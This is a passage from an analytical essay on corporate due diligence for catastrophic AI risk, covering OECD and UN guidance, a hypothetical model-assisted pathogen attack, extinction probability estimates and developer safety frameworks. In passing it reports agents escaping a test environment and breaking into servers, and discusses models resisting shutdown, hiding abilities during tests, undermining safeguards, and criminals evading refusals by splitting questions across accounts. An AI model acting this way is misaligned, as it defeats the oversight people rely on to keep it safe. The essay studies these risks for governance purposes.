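The *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) contains more instructions that companies can put into practice. Two OECD committees approved it on 26 January 2026, and according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD published it on 19 February. The guidance is voluntary but backed by governments. *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, an introduction on the OECD's website, presents it as a tool for companies that invest in, develop or use AI. G&Institute's *An Update on Global Regulations and New Enterprise Guidance by OECD* describes a wider scope, from the mining of minerals to the effects on end users. Chip makers and cloud providers may therefore also need to read it.

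The OECD guidance has six steps, four of which match the due diligence process in the UN Guiding Principles. The OECD adds a first step, in which the company builds responsible conduct into its policies and management, and a last step, in which it provides remedy or cooperates in providing it. For a frontier developer, the first step could mean giving a named person the authority to block a release and direct access to the board. Without that, the people who discover a danger may be unable to do anything about it.

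The OECD believes that companies that properly follow existing frameworks for managing AI risk will already meet many of its expectations. The main gaps it sees in those frameworks are in providing remedy and involving the people affected. This is plausible, since a developer's biologists may know how to test whether a model can explain a dangerous procedure but probably have no plan for listening to people outside the company or compensating them.

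The guidance is less obviously helpful on catastrophic harm, which its executive summary does not mention. The drafters evidently knew some of the literature, since the references include a 2023 OECD framework for responding to incidents with frontier AI. Extinction would fit easily under "potential adverse impacts", which has no upper limit, but such a general category leaves a company free to decide which impacts to look for. OECD Watch, a civil society network that had lobbied for stronger wording, complains in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the text fails to identify the many risks from AI to people and the environment, but it still considers the guidance useful.

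The UN human rights office (OHCHR), which Türk heads, published its own study on 18 June 2026, addressed mainly to governments. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that the office examined what states owe people when AI is designed, bought, sold or used, and recommended systematic due diligence throughout. The office paid particular attention to policing, borders, migration, welfare and the military, where governments use AI on people directly. CADE's *UN rights office calls for stronger human rights checks on AI systems* adds that the office found governments often buy AI from private companies under rules that may lack strong human rights standards.

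The study goes further than the OECD's general steps in recommending that states refrain from using, or prohibit altogether, any system whose serious risks nobody can effectively reduce. The office was writing about uses such as border control, not human extinction, but a rule that covers a faulty border scanner should also cover a model that its developer cannot control. According to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, the office also wanted states to fund independent risk assessments that involve the people affected, and to curb excessive claims of trade secrecy. Both measures would help with catastrophic risk, because the tests that reveal it mostly take place inside companies.

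B-Tech, a project of the same UN office, applies the Guiding Principles to technology companies. Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* summarises a conference session where B-Tech staff said that AI had outpaced regulation. They also said that companies and states share responsibility for protecting human rights when AI is deployed, with companies carrying out due diligence and states ensuring adequate protection. This is sound but too general to help a developer decide what to do about a model that might be able to design a pathogen. The Institute for Human Rights and Business is more specific about the danger. Its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* mentions large-scale harm from accidents, malicious use and loss of control, and calls for independent checks and mandatory disclosure of incidents.

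Safety researchers had made an earlier attempt to connect these subjects. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) made recommendations for the voluntary AI risk framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology was then preparing. It advised developers to consider misuse of their systems, include factors that could lead to catastrophe in their risk assessments, and identify and reduce harms to human rights. The recommendations covered human rights and catastrophe under separate headings, so a company could have assigned them to departments that didn't coordinate. Türk's call for due diligence that incorporates safety standards makes that separation harder to justify.

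### Causing, contributing and being linked

An AI product is usually the work of several companies, and what each should do about a harm depends on its involvement in the harm. The Guiding Principles distinguish three kinds of involvement.

| Involvement | When it applies | What the company should do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own acts or omissions are enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm | Expected |
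| Contributing | The company's conduct produces the harm together with the conduct of others, or leads or helps someone else to do it | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use its leverage to reduce the rest | Expected, for its part in the harm |
| Being linked | The company neither causes nor contributes, but a business relationship connects the harm to its operations, products or services | Use its leverage, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship | Not expected, though it may help |

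All three apply to potential harms as well as actual ones. A company that might contribute to a disaster should therefore deal with its contribution now. A business relationship can exist without a signed contract, such as with a supplier's supplier or a customer's customer.

The hardest distinction in practice is between contributing to a harm and being linked to it. Under the OECD's general due diligence guidance, on which its AI guidance is based, a company contributes only if its part in the harm is substantial. That depends on how far the company encouraged or enabled the harm, whether it knew or should have known that the harm was likely, and how much its precautions reduced the risk. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife that is later used in a murder has not contributed to the murder unless, for example, the buyer was shouting that he was about to kill his wife.

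A company's leverage over another party may come from a contract, a large order, technical control or a seat on a board. Leverage affects what the company can usefully do, but not whether it is responsible. When deciding whether to end a relationship, the company should consider how much leverage it has, how important the relationship is to it, how severe the harm is, and whether leaving would make things worse for people. The more severe the harm, the sooner the company should expect improvement.

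### A pathogen made with the help of a model

Suppose six members of a criminal group, none of them a virologist, want to release a virus. For four months they describe their failed experiments to a general-purpose AI model and follow its advice. They finally release the virus in a city's underground railway, and it kills 3,000 people before health workers contain it. This catastrophe is nowhere near extinction, but responsibility before the release would be divided in much the same way for a worse virus.

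In this scenario, the six criminals caused the deaths and the developer did not, because a model's advice cannot kill anybody until someone acts on it. The developer would have caused them if the model, running as an agent, had ordered the materials and paid a laboratory to do the work without instructions from anyone, because no criminal would then have stood between the developer's product and the harm. A loss of control would usually count as causing harm for the same reason, so it is the case where a developer has the least room to share the blame.

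Whether the developer contributed to the harm depends on how much the model helped, whether the developer could have foreseen the use, and what precautions it took. The model's help was trivial if it told the group only what an undergraduate textbook would have, but probably substantial if it solved problems that had defeated them for weeks. The developer could hardly claim not to have foreseen such a use, now that a model has outperformed most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. If the developer tested the model for this ability, trained it to refuse, and monitored accounts for signs of weapons work, but the group got through by posing as vaccine students and spreading their questions over 40 accounts, most people would say the developer was only linked to the harm. If it skipped the tests to match a rival's release date, it contributed.

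In either case the developer has more leverage than anyone else in the chain. It can restrict what the model answers, check the identity of people who want advanced help with biology, close accounts and warn other developers. It should do these things before an attack, however a court or an ethics committee would later classify its involvement. It must also respect its other users' privacy. Having staff read millions of private conversations in case one is about a virus would be excessive, but automated filters that send a few suspicious exchanges to a trained reviewer may be proportionate. If the developer contributed to the deaths, it owes the survivors and the bereaved a remedy. The Guiding Principles do not expect one if it was only linked to the deaths, but it should still find out how the group got past its safeguards and tell others who could be fooled in the same way.

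A **company that releases a model's weights openly** cannot close a criminal's account, see his questions or take the weights back, because anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. Its licence can forbid making weapons, but the prospect of breaching a contract won't deter people planning a massacre. Users with some technical skill can also retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

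This company therefore has nearly all of its leverage before release, so it should take its precautions then. It should test the model with any safeguards that users could remove taken out, keep dangerous material out of the training data where it can, and begin with supervised access. If the model would still give amateurs substantial help with a pathogen, the company should keep the weights private. If it released them anyway, it would count as a contributor to the harm more readily than a developer that offers the same model through monitored accounts, because it would have helped the criminals and given up the means to stop them.

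There are good reasons to release most models openly. A hospital in a poor country can run one without sending patients' records abroad, and independent researchers can examine it for faults. Before releasing a model, a company should compare it both with the latest release and with what people could do without any of the recent releases. If an equally capable model is already available for download, another release may add nothing, especially if several companies have released similar ones. But if companies compare their models only with the latest release, each can release a slightly more capable one, and these seemingly trivial steps can add up to a large increase.

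The **cloud provider** may be connected to the attack in two ways. If it rents computers to the developer, it is connected through the developer and can use their contract to influence it. For example, it could refuse to host a model that had not passed agreed safety tests. If it rents computers directly to the criminals, who use them to run the openly released model, it is much more closely connected to the harm. It still cannot monitor everything its customers do, and it should not try, because they are entitled to privacy. It can check who rents large amounts of computing power, investigate credible warnings and cut off a customer who is plainly dangerous.

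How a cloud provider responds to a warning can determine whether it contributed to a harm or was only linked to it. Suppose the police tell the provider on Monday that an account is being used to help make a virus. If the provider closes the account that afternoon, it was linked to the harm at most. If it leaves the account open until the end of the month to avoid losing a payment, it has helped the group continue. The UN human rights office reasoned similarly about banks in 2017. It described a continuum between being linked to a harm and contributing to it, and advised that a bank could move toward contributing by failing to act on what it knew. If the model is small enough to run on a desktop computer, the group may never need a cloud provider.

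The **chip maker** is further removed from the attack. Its processors could have run the model, but they also run weather forecasts and video games, and it may have sold them to a distributor who sold them to the cloud company. It is probably linked to the attack in some sense, but several companies and six criminals stand in between, and one could fairly argue that the link is no longer direct. The chip maker does not owe remedy and cannot control what a model says about viruses.

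A chip supplier has more influence over the large customers who buy tens of thousands of chips to train frontier models, particularly when they cannot easily buy equivalent chips elsewhere. It should know who those customers are and follow up signs that distributors are diverting chips to buyers who could not have bought them openly. It could also join other suppliers in expecting basic safety commitments from the companies that train the largest models. A supplier in such a strong position would have a good deal of private power over who can develop AI, so it would be better to base these conditions on public rules than on the supplier's own preferences.

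An **investor** that owns a small part of the developer would normally be linked to the harm through its shares. It should ask about tests for biological risk before investing, vote based on the answers, and join other shareholders if it is too small to influence the developer alone. Selling the shares may be right if the company refuses to change, but a sale does not make the model safer, and the next owner may ask fewer questions. If the investor had a seat on the board and pressed for release before the tests were complete, it helped cause the attack and should help provide the remedy.

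Pressure from investors can change what companies publish. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *2025 AI CIC Progress Report* (2025), a coalition of investors pressed 44 technology companies about ethical AI between 2022 and 2024, and 19 of those companies published new AI principles in that time. Some of the 19 might have done so anyway. Publishing principles also does not prevent anyone from using AI to make a virus. The coalition reached a similar conclusion about the limits of principles and has since put more effort into how companies carry them out and who is accountable for them.

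### Where the categories blur

The five roles in the example can overlap in a single company. Google trains frontier models, designs chips, rents out computing power and owns part of Anthropic. Such a company has to consider its roles together and should not defend itself by citing only the most distant one. If it holds shares in a rival developer that also rents its computers, the two connections together may give it enough leverage, even if neither would give it much alone.

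Theft does not fit the categories well. If the criminals had broken into the developer's network and stolen the weights, they would be neither its customers nor its business partners. The developer would then either have contributed to the harm or, under a strict reading, have had no responsibility for it. It seems reasonable to decide between these by looking at the developer's security. A company that left a dangerous model on a poorly protected server made the theft much easier, and the Guiding Principles count omissions as well as acts. If a government's best hackers defeated strong defences, the company contributed much less.

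The phrase "should have known" is meant to stop developers from benefiting by not testing their models. Without it, a developer that tested for pathogen risk and found it would have less excuse than one that never looked, so a cautious lawyer might advise against testing. A company that trains frontier models knows that they may help with biology, so choosing not to test leaves it in no better a position than a company that tested and ignored the result. Outsiders may still find it difficult to prove what a company should have found, particularly if only its own staff have access to the model.

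The categories work least well when many companies together make a disaster likely. Suppose that ten developers each shorten their safety tests by a week because the other nine are doing so. If one of them then loses control of a system, that company has caused the harm, but the others helped put it under pressure to test less. None of them encouraged the failure, and each one's missing week made little difference by itself. A threshold that excludes small contributions may then excuse nine companies whose combined effect was large. Türk's request that the whole sector apply agreed safety standards suits this problem better than dividing blame afterwards, because every developer could restore the lost week at the same time.

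The distinction between contributing to a harm and being linked to it also matters less for extinction-level risks. Its clearest consequence is that contributors, unlike linked companies, owe remedy, but after extinction nobody would be left to provide or receive it. Linked companies are still expected to use their leverage beforehand, in proportion to the severity of the harm. A cloud provider or major investor that could prevent an uncontrollable model from being deployed should therefore do so, even if the developer would cause the disaster.

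## How to weigh an extreme harm of uncertain probability

Companies with AI products also have ordinary harms to address, and they cannot put their best people on every harm at once. Under the UN Guiding Principles, they should start with the most severe. An engineer would usually rank harms by severity multiplied by probability. The two rules often lead to the same decision, but they can lead to different ones when a harm is as extreme and uncertain as extinction.

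### Ranking by severity

According to the UN's guide to interpreting the Principles, a harm can be severe because of its scale, scope or irremediability alone. A single wrongful death is severe even though it affects only one person. Compensation matters only as far as it restores people to their earlier position, so a company cannot make a permanent injury remediable by setting money aside for it. Severity also depends on how a harm compares with the others the company has identified, as Ruggie explained in his commentary on Principle 24, so extinction ranks first on any list that includes it.

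Principle 24 gives harms that delay would make irremediable the same priority as the most severe harms. The interpretive guide gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers. If the company waits too long, they will have moved away to look for other jobs and it can no longer simply reinstate them. An AI developer can correct an insulting chatbot next month, but it cannot take back published model weights, so it has to test them before publishing. The rule about delay also helps data labellers more than a ranking by severity alone would, because a counsellor may be able to treat their trauma this year, but in five years it may be permanent.

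Under Principle 14, severity also determines how elaborate a company's precautions should be. The guide mentions a firm with fewer than ten staff that needs much more thorough checks than its size suggests because it trades minerals from a conflict zone. The same applies to a nine-person start-up that trains a model to design viruses.

According to the guide, probability may help a company decide what to do first "in some circumstances", but a low probability by itself "cannot justify reducing the priority of efforts to mitigate the risk" if the harm is severe. This is sensible because the people who estimate the probability usually work for the company that profits from the activity, while other people would suffer the harm. If companies could discount unlikely harms, they would benefit from optimistic estimates.

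Later guidance for AI gives likelihood more weight, as engineers do. The OECD advises companies to prioritise the most significant risks by both severity and likelihood, and suggests setting risk-tolerance thresholds for each. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025) bases a method for testing models on the UN Guiding Principles and adds likelihood to the three parts of severity, as many practitioners already do. A developer that uses probabilities can therefore cite respectable precedents, although it is no longer strictly following the UN's ranking.

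### Multiplying probability by harm

The engineer's rule is short:

risk = probability × harm

If an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing all 8.2 billion people alive, the expected death toll is 820,000 a year. If the chance is 1 in a billion, the expected toll falls to 8.2 a year.

Suppose the developer of that system also knows for certain that working conditions at its contractors will cause lasting psychological injuries to 10,000 data labellers this year. The table counts each injury as one death, which simplifies the comparison and favours the labellers.

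| Yearly probability of extinction | Expected deaths a year | First priority by probability × harm | First priority by severity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | Extinction | Extinction |
| 1 in 820,000 | 10,000 | Neither | Extinction |
| 1 in a billion | 8.2 | The labellers | Extinction |

The middle row is the break-even point, and a company can calculate it for any certain harm:

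break-even probability = (people harmed × weight of each harm) ÷ 8.2 billion

A death has a weight of 1, and most injuries have a lower weight. If each labeller's injury counts as a tenth of a death, the break-even probability of extinction falls to 1 in 8.2 million a year, and extinction takes priority at any higher probability.

If the probability of extinction is 1 in 10,000, the two rules agree. At 1 in a billion, it would be hard to defend leaving 10,000 people injured in order to work on extinction first. Ranking by severity alone would still require this at 1 in a trillion, when the expected toll is one death every 122 years. And because no company can reduce the risk to exactly zero, a company that ranks this way might never finish the first item on its list.

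Ranking by severity has a more practical weakness, even when the risk of extinction is high. A developer may have to choose between funding better screening for biological misuse and better monitoring of its agents. If both measures address a route to extinction, the harms are equally severe, so ranking them doesn't help the developer choose. The developer needs to know how much each measure would reduce the probability of extinction.

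Multiplying the probability of extinction by the number of deaths also has faults. Either everybody dies from extinction in a given year or nobody does, so a year with 8.2 such deaths could never occur. An average over many trials is useful to an insurer with a million policies, but humanity would not survive a bad result to benefit from the good ones. And if the estimated yearly chance of extinction is wrong by a factor of a thousand, the expected deaths will be too.

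It seems sensible for a company to use severity to decide which harms it must investigate seriously, however unlikely they look at first, and then to use probability to choose between measures. This is compatible with the UN guide, because the guide's ranking only determines what a company does first when it cannot do everything. This approach also depends less on accurate probability estimates. A developer that knows one safeguard would halve a risk and another would cut it by a tenth can prefer the first without knowing how large the risk is.

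The developer must also specify what a probability refers to. Raman and colleagues estimate likelihood from how often a model produces a bad output and how often people use it for that task, so a rare failure in a common task can still be a substantial risk. For example, a model that gives serious help with a weapon in one of every billion conversations will do so about once a day if it handles a billion conversations a day.

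### How far the estimates differ

To calculate expected deaths, a developer needs an estimate of the probability of extinction. Published estimates range from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, and much of the variation comes from differences in who answered and what they were asked.

AI Impacts, a research group in California, has run the best-known series of surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Almost all the questions stayed the same across the first three, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). For one question, respondents had to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, would exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *Forecasting AI Progress*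 (2022) gives the full wording, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the first results.

A later question, without that assumption, was about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the question and the 2023 results. The 2024 results appeared only in September 2026, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes them in detail.

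In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record on earlier questions) debated each other's estimates before giving their final ones.

| Date | Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI researchers | An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | Median 5% |
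| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI specialists in the same tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no time limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | AI researchers | The same as in 2023 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. In 2024, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that the share answering at least 10% in the 2023 survey ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on the version of the question.

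Some current and former AI lab employees give higher figures, often for a much shorter period. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In interviews published by the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, while Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that the organisers found interviewees through their own contacts and that safety team members were over-represented.

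*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collected estimates from well-known individuals, partly from Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI. They range from less than 0.01%, from the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Such lists can mislead. This one gives 46% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but in the 2023 post behind that figure, 46% was his probability that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most people would die in that time at 20%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

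### What the estimates can support

With some simplification, a company can put these figures into the calculation above. If the yearly risk is constant, 10% in a decade is about 1% a year, or 86 million expected deaths. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or 400,000 expected deaths. LeCun gave no period, but 0.01% spread over a century would be 1 in a million a year, or 8,200 expected deaths. That is just below the break-even point with the 10,000 labellers, so a company using LeCun's figure would put the labellers first, while one using either of the other two would put extinction first. Even a developer that rejects its most frightened employees' estimates should treat extinction as a priority if it accepts the superforecasters' estimate, including when it accounts for only a tenth of the risk.

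The survey question about AI advances covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so multiplying 18.3% by 8.2 billion does not give an expected number of deaths. The question also covers all future AI, whereas a developer deciding whether to release one model needs to know how much risk that model would add, and none of these surveys covered that.

Experts' answers depend more on wording than one might expect. In the 2024 survey, researchers estimated a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the full automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, they gave 2098. Since two such similar questions about timing can produce answers 56 years apart, the difference between a 5% and a 10% estimate of the chance of extinction may mean little.

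The samples have problems too. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in 2024, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. People with strong views may have been more willing to answer, and researchers at frontier companies were probably under-represented because they now publish less at the conferences the survey drew on. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that critics have underestimated how robust the method is. The method is certainly better than polling the audience at an event on the subject. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and existential risk, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%.

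Readers can easily misread figures from panels of forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report on its newer expert panel after criticism recorded in a discussion of the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The report had presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had estimated the share of panel members who would later say that a rapid scenario best matched events. An expert could expect 23% of the panel to say so and still think rapid progress was very unlikely.

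The biggest problem is that nobody can check a forecast of extinction against experience. A weather forecaster who regularly gives a 10% chance of rain soon finds out whether it rains on about one in ten of those days. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a few years, and it is unclear how well their skill carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He was right that nobody knows how to estimate it, so it is difficult to put much weight on the 10% figure.

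About half the researchers who answered the surveys put the risk at 10% or more, so a developer still cannot claim that only cranks take it seriously. But Portfolio also cites a study of over 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. The two findings are compatible, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance in the distant future and worry more about fake videos this year.

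### Numerical limits in other industries

Even a reliable probability would leave the question of how much risk is acceptable. Regulators of other dangerous technologies have answered with numbers.

The British Health and Safety Executive says an industrial activity should expose a member of the public to at most a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these two levels, the operator must reduce the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. A system with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing extinction would expose everyone on Earth to the upper limit. Hubinger's figure would be about 100 times that limit.

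American nuclear regulators chose a stricter target in 1986. For someone living near a nuclear plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents, or roughly 1 in 2 million a year. Their benchmark for the plant itself is a chance of severe core damage below 1 in 10,000 for each year a reactor runs.

For aircraft, regulators want any single system failure that could destroy the plane to have a probability of no more than about 1 in a billion per flight hour. They derived the figure from the accident record. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems. The regulators assumed that a plane had about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the risk among them:

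(1 in 1,000,000 × 0.1) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

Most of these limits protect an individual or a single aircraft. Regulators are often less willing to accept one accident that kills a hundred people than a hundred accidents that kill one each. Dutch planners have used a guideline for industrial sites in which the yearly probability of an accident killing N or more people should stay below

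0.001 ÷ N²

The formula's limit is 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths and would be about 1 in 67 billion trillion for 8.2 billion deaths. The planners never meant the formula for extinction, and no developer could show that it met such a limit. But the result shows that a company cannot simply adopt an accepted limit from another industry, because the answer depends on which industry it chooses.

Engineers can work with small probabilities partly because they can break an accident into steps they understand. A reactor core melts if, for example, the outside power fails, the backup generators fail and the operators cannot restore cooling in time. If the probabilities of these steps are 1 in 100, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the combined probability is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying them is valid only if each is the probability of that step given the earlier failures. At Fukushima in 2011, the same earthquake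 cut off the outside power and caused the tsunami that flooded most of the backup generators. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima, at least five large power reactors have suffered serious core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is worse than the American benchmark, although many of those years came from older designs.

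The same attack could defeat several AI safeguards. Suppose a developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters the model's answers and has a second model monitor accounts. If each safeguard misses one attack in 100 and they fail independently, one attack in a million succeeds. If the same disguise fools all three, one in 100 succeeds. A developer that multiplies the three failure rates without testing whether the safeguards fail independently could underestimate the chance that an attack succeeds by a factor of 10,000.

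### Quantitative risk models for AI

In 2025 researchers began to build models of this kind for AI. SaferAI, a non-profit organisation in Paris, published nine for cyberattacks. Each one divides an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the numbers in a formula that is, in simplified form:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

In an invented example, 50 groups each attempt four attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $2 million of damage. The total harm is $20 million a year. If AI raises these numbers to 60 groups, six attempts and 8%, the harm rises to $57.6 million, although no factor has doubled. SaferAI asked experts how a model's score on standard hacking tests would change each factor, and also used language models to simulate experts. It then drew randomly from the estimates many times to produce a range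 of outcomes. This method is useful because a developer can measure the test score, but estimating the number of successful attacks from that score still requires judgement.

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. That increase means at least 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. A developer can use such a result to decide what to spend on safeguards without settling whether a human-caused epidemic could lead to extinction.

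Loss of control is much harder to model. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) had weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones in simple games and measured how the overseers' success depended on the gap in ability. For a gap similar to that between a strong and a middling chess player, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game but only about 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a hidden fault in code. These figures suggest that oversight could weaken quickly as models improve. They do not measure the probability of losing control in practice, because a real system might not try to deceive its overseers and a company can use other defences.

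These models are most informative for catastrophes well short of extinction, where estimates can start from records of past attacks and outbreaks. For loss of control over AI, a precise estimate would mostly reflect the assumptions behind it.

### Acceptance criteria in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, lets developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk instead of imposing a single numerical limit. A developer that signs its safety chapter must estimate, in numbers or words, the probability and severity of the largest risks, which include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For each risk, it must then define and justify its criteria, and go ahead only if the risk meets them.

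The criteria must include measurable tiers based on what a model can do, much like the capability thresholds in companies' own safety frameworks. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. A company may add probability estimates, and it must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the chance that its tests missed some of what the model can do.

Tiers based on abilities make sense while nobody can estimate the chance of extinction. A test can show whether a model solves a virology problem, but not whether it adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk to humanity. But the company still decides how much risk a tier represents. Two developers could sign the Code and consider the same tier acceptable, even if one privately put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in a million. It would help if each published its estimate, even as a wide range, so that outsiders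 could compare it with the limits for reactors and aircraft and ask why AI deserved a looser one.

### Precaution and far-fetched disasters

If a harm is bad enough, even a minute probability of it seems to require action, and people can link almost any activity to a minute probability of disaster. A chemistry teacher might inspire a pupil who later makes a weapon that kills everyone, and nobody can prove that the chance is zero. If companies and governments ranked harms by severity alone, they would have to address chemistry lessons before lead in drinking water. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that precaution, taken literally, forbids every course of action, including the precautions themselves. For example, a ban on teaching chemistry might prevent a pupil from inventing a medicine that would stop the next plague.

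Precaution should apply only once evidence has made the route to disaster plausible. International judges set a similar standard when they required states to act on plausible indications of harm from seabed mining. Anyone who raises the alarm should be able to describe how the harm would come about and offer evidence for at least some of the steps. A chemistry teacher poses no special danger by this standard, since nothing connects ordinary lessons to human extinction except the fact that the future is unknown.

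Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists who reviewed its safety relied on observation rather than an estimate of how unlikely this was. They pointed out that cosmic rays had been producing equally violent collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and that the Earth and the stars were still there. This was as strong a reason to rule out that particular danger as anyone could reasonably ask for.

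Developers cannot give a comparable answer for AI. A model has already outperformed most experts at troubleshooting virology protocols, and agents have escaped a test environment and broken into another company's servers. These are steps on two of the routes that researchers worry about, but nobody has demonstrated the remaining steps, such as a pathogen that reaches almost everyone or an AI system that permanently resists being shut down. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. In it, 30.4% considered it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8% considered it not at all plausible. The survey is small, and opinions cannot replace evidence about the missing steps, but there is far more reason to take this risk seriously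 than there is in the case of the chemistry lesson.

A company might still dismiss the danger by calculating a very small probability for it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that such a calculation may itself be wrong. The true risk combines two possibilities:

risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

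Suppose a developer calculates a 1 in a billion yearly chance of extinction, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument contains a serious mistake. If the yearly risk would be 1 in 1,000 in that case, the overall risk is about 1 in a million. Expected deaths rise from 8.2 a year to about 8,200, nearly all of them from the possibility of a mistake. AI safety is a young science, so its experts probably make serious mistakes more often than 1 time in 1,000. A developer should distrust very small figures, including its own, until people who would gain nothing from a low answer have tried to find the mistake.

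Requiring a plausible route to harm means missing some real dangers. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons around 1930 as safe gases for refrigerators, and chemists did not work out how they could destroy the ozone layer until 1974. A rule that required evidence of a route would have allowed them for those four decades. Society probably has to accept some mistakes of this kind, because the alternative is to forbid every new product. But a company that relies on the absence of evidence should at least have looked for it, and a frontier developer can look far more easily than anyone outside because it has the model.

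## How developers' safety frameworks manage catastrophic risk

Most leading developers have published rules for finding dangerous abilities in their own models and deciding what to do about them. These safety frameworks set out which safeguards each ability requires, and sometimes when to halt development or deployment. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more joined later.

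Twelve companies had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to the latest edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR compares the companies' promises but does not grade how well they keep them.

### From a dangerous ability to a decision

A developer starts by identifying the AI abilities that could lead to catastrophe. Most of the companies in METR's comparison chose help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research, which could make progress too fast for people to oversee. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria for its main list. The ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to harm. That harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

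Most of these criteria are sensible, and the first is a version of the rule that precaution needs a plausible route to disaster. The requirement for a measurement is more doubtful. OpenAI keeps several abilities on a secondary list for further research, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, hide its abilities during tests, and undermine safeguards. A model would need abilities like these to escape human control, so OpenAI has less formal protection against one of the most direct routes to extinction than against hacking.

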